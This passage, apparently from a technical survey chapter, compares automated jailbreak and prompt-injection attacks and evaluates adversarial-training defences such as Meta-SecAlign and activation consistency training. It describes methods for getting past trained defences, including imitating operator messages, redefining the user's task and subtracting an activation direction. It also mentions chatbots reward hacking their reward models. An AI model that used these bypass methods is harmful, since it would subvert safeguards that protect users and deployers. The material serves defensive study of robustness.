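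Comparisons of attacks should also account for computing time. Suya and colleagues compared two attacks on image classifiers that run entirely on surrogates. One was slightly worse after 100 steps, but its steps were nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both attacks ran for 30 minutes.

Luo and Han sorted 19 jailbreaks into classes and gave every attack in a class the same number of queries. They also included a baseline that repeated the plain request. The four attacks that use an attacker model each had 80 queries per request. On Claude Sonnet 4, two of them did worse than the plain request, which succeeded 9% of the time. Query limits ranged from 5 to 80 across classes, so success rates from different classes are not directly comparable.

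In PISmith's main tests, Yin and colleagues gave all the trained attackers the same base model and training data, so that part of the comparison is fair. But they reported the trained attackers' success with both one attempt and ten, and gave only single-attempt results for templates and searches. The best search's 21% should therefore be compared with PISmith's 87% on one attempt, not its 100% on ten. Even that comparison is uneven, because PISmith had used 15,000 training queries, while each search started from scratch on every case. On AgentDojo, PISmith was compared only with fixed templates, and the main results don't include an untrained model given PISmith's prompt.

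When Wen and colleagues tested RL-Hammer, the attacker never succeeded against GPT-4o before training, but succeeded 98% of the time after it. Against Llama-3.1-8B, which had no special defence, the untrained attacker succeeded 25% of the time, less than the 31% success rate when the attack goal was inserted without rewriting. Having a language model write the injection therefore gave no advantage without training.

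To illustrate the whole procedure, suppose a team trains an attacker model called Lantern to write hotel reviews that make a travel assistant book the wrong room. Lantern makes 10,000 training attempts on the assistant, and is given each traveller's request and ten tries per traveller. The team reports a 60% success rate on 200 travellers, compared with 15% for a fixed template that gets one try. The table shows what the team might find by following the procedure. All the numbers are invented.

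| Attack | Practice runs | Sees the request | Tries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0 | No | 1 | 15% |
| Template | 0 | No | 10 | 22% |
| Best of 100 templates, chosen in practice | 10,000 | No | 10 | 33% |
| Untrained model | 0 | Yes | 10 | 36% |
| Untrained model, shown the best texts from practice | 10,000 | Yes | 10 | 48% |
| Lantern | 10,000 | Yes | 1 | 38% |
| Lantern | 10,000 | No | 10 | 44% |
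| Lantern | 10,000 | Yes | 10 | 60% |

The headline gap is 45 percentage points, but fine-tuning adds only 12 points over the untrained model, which reaches 48% with the same practice runs, request and tries. With 200 travellers, the standard error of that 12-point difference is about 5 points, so the gain is probably real. Fine-tuning also seems to help without the request, where Lantern leads the best practised template by 11 points.

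Lantern scores 16 points lower without the request and 22 points lower with only one try. The loss from removing both may not equal the sum of these losses, because the two kinds of access can affect each other. For example, ten tries may be more useful when the attacker can fit each one to the request.

These results don't show that Lantern needs less access than a template. To test that, the team trains a new version on a surrogate, without letting it practise on the real assistant or see the requests. Suppose this version succeeds on 20% of travellers with ten tries. The template succeeds on 22% under the same conditions, so an attacker who can't practise on the assistant would have no reason to train a model.

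## Adversarial training as a defence

In adversarial training, a developer generates attacked inputs, trains the model to respond to them correctly, and then tests whether it has become harder to attack. Because the developer has the model's weights, they can train it on stronger attacks than most outsiders could run.

### The min-max objective

Suppose $x$ is a clean input, $y$ is the correct output, and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of attacked versions of $x$ that the model should withstand. Adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

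$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)} L_\theta(x',y)\Big].$$

The loss $L_\theta(x',y)$ is high when the model gets $x'$ wrong. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the version of the input with the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training step, which changes the weights to lower the loss on that input. The two steps repeat because the worst attack on the old weights may not be the worst on the new weights.

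Nobody can try every possible text, so the inner search is always incomplete. Suppose three edited versions of a hotel review have losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 2.5. If the search stops after the first two, the model is trained on the second and the search misses the third, which is the most damaging. An incomplete search also makes a model look safer in testing than it is, since the highest loss it finds can't exceed the true maximum.

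Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from research on image classifiers, where training on weak or ready-made attacks quickly failed against adaptive ones. Only training that optimised new attacks against the model throughout the process gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. Many defences for language models instead train on a fixed set of attacks.

### What each kind of training simulates

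Developers can make the attacked inputs in several ways, which correspond to attackers with different access.

| Training input | How the developer makes it | Access it simulates |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly edited text | Inserts, deletes or swaps characters and words | No queries |
| Text with gradient-guided swaps | Uses the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens | Full weights |
| Perturbed embeddings | Shifts the vectors that represent the tokens | Full weights, plus the power to change the model's internal inputs |
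| Injected content | Adds an unrelated sentence or a copy of the search query | No queries, though copying the query requires knowing it |
| Preference pairs | Adds a second instruction and marks the reply that ignores it as better | No queries, with a fixed template |

A model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) perturbs these embeddings in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping the total change below a set limit. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real words, so nobody could type them into a prompt. But because embeddings can change by any small amount, PGD avoids GCG's slow search through whole tokens.

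### Training models that score text

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared all of these methods except preference pairs by training a retriever, a reranker (the slower model that reorders retrieved passages) and a reward model (which rates a chatbot's replies during its training). All three models score texts, so a successful attack is easy to define. It makes an irrelevant passage outscore a relevant one, or a bad reply outscore a good one.

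For random edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, they added a squared hinge penalty to the ordinary training loss. If $s(d)$ is the score of the original text and $s(d')$ is the score of the altered one, the penalty can be written as

$$P=\max\big(0,\;s(d')-s(d)\big)^2.$$

Suppose a hotel review scores 1.2 for a search and an edited version scores 1.7. The penalty $P$ is $(1.7-1.2)^2=0.25$. If the edited version scores 1.0 instead, the penalty is zero, because the edit didn't help the attacker. The training loss is $L_{\text{task}}+wP$, where the weight $w$ sets the strength of the adversarial training. With $w=2$, the reranker's medium setting for random edits, the first edit adds 0.5 to the loss.

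The penalty for inserting the search query applies when an irrelevant passage containing the query outscores a relevant passage without it. Embedding training adds the task loss on the perturbed vectors to the loss on the clean ones, with no hinge penalty. Tamber and colleagues also tried training the models to give paraphrases similar scores.

The random edits, token swaps and PGD each took only one step during training. The test attacks were much stronger. Each random-edit or token-swap attack kept 16 versions of a text and tried 16 changes to each for up to 512 steps, so it could score up to $16\times16\times512=131{,}072$ candidates per text. One kind of swap used the victim's gradients, as in training. Another used a masked language model, which suggests words that fit a gap in the text, and needed only the victim's scores.

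The table shows the results for rerankers at medium training strength. The first three attack columns give the success rate and the average number of steps, with failures counted as 512 steps. The last column gives the average score on ordinary ranking tasks.

| Training | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Inserted query | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
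| None | 94.2%, 122 | 97.9%, 62 | 93.8%, 88 | 21.1% | 3.08% | 61.5 |
| Random edits | 75.6%, 270 | 95.2%, 106 | 90.7%, 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% | 62.1 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2%, 202 | 88.3%, 178 | 91.4%, 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% | 61.5 |
| Embeddings | 91.1%, 168 | 97.6%, 76 | 94.9%, 91 | 20.1% | 3.29% | 62.2 |
| Injected content | 96.2%, 112 | 100%, 52 | 95.9%, 82 | 0.20% | 0.03% | 61.9 |
| Paraphrases | 95.9%, 114 | 98.3%, 55 | 94.5%, 88 | 21.1% | 2.57% | 62.3 |
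| Combined | 80.8%, 273 | 94.5%, 151 | 92.4%, 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% | 62.4 |

Training on random edits also slowed both kinds of token swap but didn't reduce the success of inserted sentences. Training on injected content nearly eliminated successful insertions but made the reranker slightly easier to attack with edits. Training the reward model on injected content, however, also made it harder to attack with edits, by more than embedding training did.

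The combined method leaves out only paraphrases. It perturbs the embeddings of every token in a training batch and randomly assigns each text either random edits, gradient-guided swaps or injected content. It gave the most consistent protection, although training on a single attack sometimes worked better against that attack. The next table compares the other two kinds of model with and without combined training.

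| Model | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, no adversarial training | 99.7%, 63 | 100%, 16 | 100%, 34 | 31.2% | 57.0 |
| Retriever, combined | 93.5%, 163 | 100%, 24 | 100%, 44 | 10.4% | 57.7 |
| Reward model, no adversarial training | 93.3%, 98 | 95.3%, 94 | 99.3%, 49 | 2.33% | 63.3 |
| Reward model, combined | 62.7%, 276 | 64.7%, 272 | 97.0%, 83 | 0.03% | 62.9 |

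Adversarial training barely changed performance on ordinary tasks. The combined method improved the retriever and the reranker by less than one point and lowered the reward model's score by 0.4 points.

Masked-model swaps still succeeded more than 90% of the time on all three models. They need less access than gradient-guided swaps, yet the combined reward model was far less robust to them. A developer who tested only with gradient-guided swaps would have missed this weakness.

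Bigger models weren't reliably safer. Tamber and colleagues tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models with no known adversarial training. Inserted sentences raised the score in 0.46% of trials on the 1-billion-parameter model and 2.01% on the 8-billion-parameter model. The middle size was the hardest to attack with edits.

### How a weak test hides a weak defence

Tamber and colleagues repeated the random-edit attack on the retriever with a smaller search that kept eight versions, tried eight changes to each and stopped after 128 steps. The adversarially trained retriever in this test had the strongest setting for random edits.

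| Retriever | Up to 8,192 candidates | Up to 131,072 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Trained on random edits | 9.28% | 78.01% |

Training seems to prevent almost nine in ten of the successes in the smaller search, but it prevents about two in ten in the larger search, which had 16 times the budget. Training still made the attack slower, which matters to an attacker who pays for queries or faces rate limits.

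### When the chatbot is the attacker

Reward models also face a kind of attack that involves no outsider. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a chatbot to write replies that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates certain bad replies, the chatbot can learn to produce them, which researchers call reward hacking. The chatbot then acts like an attacker model with score feedback, and the reward model is its victim.

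Tamber and colleagues trained some Llama chatbots with ordinary reward models and others with adversarially trained (robust) ones. Gemini 3 Flash, another language model, then compared the chatbots' replies to 1,774 prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter chatbot, the version trained with the robust reward model won 46–47% of comparisons and lost 39–43%, depending on the settings. The chatbots trained with robust reward models also stayed closer to the original model during training, which is consistent with less reward hacking.

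The medium-strength reward model was also slightly more accurate on ordinary comparisons than the one without adversarial training, which could explain its advantage. But a stronger version was only about as accurate as the one without adversarial training and still produced a better chatbot, so robustness probably helped too. This evidence is indirect, because the study didn't count how often each chatbot exploited an error in the reward model.

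### Meta-SecAlign and preference pairs

A language model that writes text can fail in too many ways for a simple score comparison to capture. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to prefer replies that ignore an injection, building on an earlier method called SecAlign.

The application puts outside data in its own labelled part of the prompt, separate from the developer's and user's instructions. The training set contains requests with a second instruction hidden in that data. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a hotel review, and the review ends with an unrelated question about geography. The preferred reply, $y_w$, summarises the review, while the rejected reply, $y_l$, answers the geography question.

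Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. For a prompt $x$, let

$$m(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

measure how much more likely training has made a reply $y$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[m(y_w)-m(y_l)]\big),$$

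where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a change. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is $-\log 0.5\approx0.69$. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and training doubles the probability of the good reply and divides that of the bad one by 1,000. The loss falls to about 0.38.

Chen and colleagues chose the injected instructions at random from an ordinary dataset and inserted them with simple templates. Their training had no inner maximisation, meaning that they did not search for the injection that would work best on the current weights.

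The original SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data, and its models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, that was often the user's own request. Meta-SecAlign puts 45% of injections at the start and 45% at the end, and uses a fake conversation turn at the end for the other 10%. It also takes both replies in each training pair from the undefended model, so the model doesn't learn another model's writing style.

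The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. The first two rows show the share of ordinary tasks completed, and the others show attack success rates.

| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Web navigation tasks (WASP) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Fixed injections, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Fixed injections, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
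| Fixed injections in text tasks (SEP) | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| GCG with full weights (AlpacaFarm) | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect score against AgentDojo injections is weak evidence of security, because the agent completed only 6% of its tasks and so had few chances to do anything harmful. Varying the position of the injections in the training data accounted for most of the difference in usefulness. When the model was trained on the same self-generated replies but with every injection at the end, it completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks.

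The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% is unusual. The undefended Llama model often failed to make a usable tool call or kept restarting its calls, and training happened to fix both problems. On the other models that Chen and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, usefulness fell by one or two points.

### Trained defences against adaptive attacks

Fixed injections rarely worked on Meta-SecAlign, but GCG succeeded nearly half the time with full access to the weights. Attackers without the weights can also break it. Chen and colleagues tested AutoInject and six hand-written templates against Meta-SecAlign-70B on the hardest AgentDojo tasks. The templates succeeded in 0 to 3.12% of cases, while AutoInject succeeded in 21.88%. The agent completed about as many of the user's tasks under AutoInject as without an attack, so a user might not have noticed it.

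These percentages are consistent with one and seven successes out of 32 cases, so the test was probably small. AutoInject could also query the victim hundreds of times per case. The study doesn't report results for an untrained attacker given the same number of queries against this model, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from training the attacker rather than from making more attempts.

Nasr and colleagues found a much larger gap on AgentDojo, where their evolutionary search reached a 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign. The defence's developers had reported 2% for fixed attacks. The search had more feedback than AutoInject and a stronger model writing the attacks. On other tasks, PISmith reached 87% against the smaller Meta-SecAlign-8B.

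Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, including Meta-SecAlign. For each defence, they chose an attack that they thought would work well, with methods including reinforcement learning and search.

| Defence | Approach | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Trains the model on simulated injections | RL | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on preference pairs | Search | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Changes the model's internal response to harmful requests | RL | 100% |
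| RPO | Optimises a protective prompt against known jailbreaks | RL | 98% |
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark off parts of the prompt or repeat the user's request | Search | over 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Search | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

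The first three defences all involve training the model. The RL attacker usually got past them by imitating messages from the system's operator. The models had learned to resist the attacks in their training sets, but had not been trained against an attacker that could keep adjusting its wording.

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, did use the min-max objective to fine-tune its detector, which had caught nearly all earlier attacks. Nasr and colleagues' RL attacker still bypassed it in every case by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it. Optimising attacks during training helps only if the search covers the kind of attack that someone later uses.

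These results can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different tasks and attacks. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so a defence that fails in their tests could still stop casual attackers.

In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them. A defence trained against automated attackers could therefore remain weak against people.

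### Activation consistency training

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often hundreds or thousands of tokens, before they answer. This makes preference training harder, because each training reply includes a long chain of reasoning. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* studies a method that doesn't need to train on this reasoning.

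Activation consistency training (ACT) compares a clean prompt with an attacked version of it. For prompt injection, the clean version lacks the injected instruction. For jailbreaks, it is the harmful request in plain words, which the original model would usually refuse. Training makes the model's activations on the attacked prompt match those of the original model on the clean one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(p_{\text{attacked}})[\ell,t]-h_{\text{base}}(p_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\big\|^2.$$

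Here $h[\ell,t]$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ at token $t$. The sum covers only the final tokens that the two prompts share. There are usually about six of these, and they mark the start of the model's turn. The aim is for the model to start reasoning from the same internal state whether or not the attack is present.

The researchers compared ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains the model to give the same reasoning and answer to the attacked prompt as it gave to the clean one. Both methods used the same 500 simulated injections and 500 ordinary prompts. The researchers then trained a new attacker against each defended model, using a method like AutoInject's. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of eight texts made the model begin its reply with a chosen word.

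| Model | Fixed attacks: ACT | Fixed attacks: BCT | Trained attacker: no defence | Trained attacker: ACT | Trained attacker: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 1.0% | 100% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 2.5% | 96.3% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 17.8% | 90.9% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 27.6% | 100% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 3.1% | 100% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

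ACT did better than BCT against trained attackers on every model except Phi-4, but many attacks still succeeded. On Gemma, neither defence helped much, and a more detailed table in the paper lists a 100% attack success rate against both.

ACT was more effective against jailbreaks. Without a defence, trained attackers succeeded on 88–100% of harmful requests. With ACT, they succeeded on at most 1% for three models, but 14% for Qwen3-1.7B and 33% for Gemma. However, each jailbreak attacker had only about 1,800 training attempts, compared with about 19,200 for each injection attacker, so jailbreak attackers trained for longer might do better.

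One experiment suggests that ACT works on jailbreaks by settling the refusal before the model's reasoning begins. The researchers replaced the defended model's reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model had already decided to help. Models with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, while most models with BCT usually complied.

An attacker with the weights could probably undo ACT's protection. The researchers found a single direction in the activations that accounts for much of ACT's effect, similar to the refusal direction described earlier. When they subtracted enough of it from the defended Qwen3-8B, the model complied with most jailbreaks again. ACT is therefore better suited to models behind an API than to models with public weights.

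### Whether fixed attacks predict query attacks

An attacker with query access can always start with the published templates, so a model that fails against them will also fail against a query attack. A model can resist the templates and still fail against a query attack. In the table above, fixed attacks almost never worked on Gemma with ACT, but the trained attacker nearly always succeeded.

Fixed attacks can also rank defences and models in the wrong order. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better than ACT against fixed attacks but worse against the trained attacker. With either defence, Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B were the two easiest models to beat with fixed attacks and the two hardest to beat with the trained attacker. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, but these results give no reason to treat a low success rate for fixed templates as a measure of how well a model resists an attacker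 who can query it.

The same problem affects commercial models. In the Meta-SecAlign tests, fixed InjecAgent injections worked on GPT-5 0.5% of the time and on Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.1% of the time. RL-Hammer's attackers, trained against those models, reached 72% on GPT-5 and 92% on Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same benchmark. The two studies set up their tests differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

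Protection can also be limited to certain kinds of task, even against fixed attacks. GPT-5 followed 52.6% of injections in SEP's ordinary text tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro followed 74.6%, although both resisted nearly all the fixed injections in agent tasks. This may be because their developers concentrated on agents, where an injection can do more damage.

Meta's researchers helped create Meta-SecAlign and released its weights, which let outsiders train attackers against it and inspect the results. Defences inside commercial models are harder to study because companies keep many of the details private. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's July 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 5 and a 2026 study by Wallace and colleagues as proprietary work on stronger adaptive injections, but they don't describe the training in either.

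### The costs of robustness

Some defences make a model less useful, and the size of the loss varies widely. Meta-SecAlign lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by at most 2.7 percentage points on eight tests of usefulness. ACT caused larger losses on some reasoning models. Training GPT-OSS-20B with ACT to resist injections lowered its accuracy from 83.1% to 74.9% on a general-knowledge exam and from 88.8% to 72.1% on clean classification tasks. BCT reduced Phi-4's accuracy on the same classification tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%.

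Yin and colleagues found a similar trade-off among the defences they attacked with PISmith. Defences that preserved usefulness were generally easier to break, and the ones that resisted the attack often blocked harmless text too. They compared filters and protective prompts around one small model, so their results don't prove that every trained defence has this trade-off.

Running the inner attack also takes computing power. Tamber and colleagues' combined method took about 20 hours on one H100 graphics card for the retriever and 40 hours on four H100s for the reranker. They don't report how long ordinary training takes, so it's unclear how much time the method added. Testing can also take a lot of computation. The gradient-guided attack took about a day on one H100 for each reward model.

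Preference training and ACT need less compute because they avoid an inner search for attacks. ACT can also store the clean activations before training begins. Neither method adds computation when the finished model answers a user, unlike defences that run a separate filter.

### Retraining against new attacks

A developer could repeat the process by training an attacker against the current model, training the model on that attacker's successful attacks, and then training a fresh attacker against the new model. This extends the min-max objective over repeated rounds, with a learned attacker as the inner search. None of the studies in this section follows a language model through several such rounds.

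In Tamber and colleagues' study, a single round of strong training on random edits raised the average number of steps for that attack on the retriever from 63 to 263. But the average for masked-model swaps rose only from 34 to 46, and they still succeeded 99.7% of the time. This suggests that a developer who retrained only on the latest attack could make that attack much slower but do little against the others.

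The study of ranking attacks by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, comes closest to testing repeated retraining. Training the victim model in stages to rank promoted documents low nearly eliminated the attacker's top-ten results. This is encouraging, but the attacker used the same general method throughout.

Even partial protection can make it harder to train an attacker, because rarer successes give the attacker model less to learn from. But the curriculum in *Climbing the Hill* avoids this problem by starting with easier victim models. Attackers can also keep their old models and improve them, as defenders can.

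Adversarial training is most likely to help if the developer varies the attacks, keeps old ones in the training set, and tests each new model with both a freshly trained attacker and human testers. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating resistance to any automated attack as the goal, because a model can learn to resist that attack without becoming safer in general.

Developers can also train agents to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions, as the AutoInject team suggests. This defence doesn't depend on the agent recognising an attack. When the team tested Claude Haiku 4.5, it consistently asked for clarification before acting, so the simulated attack could not continue. If agents asked for confirmation, an injection would also have to get past the user, but frequent questions would make the agent slower and might teach people to approve requests without reading them.
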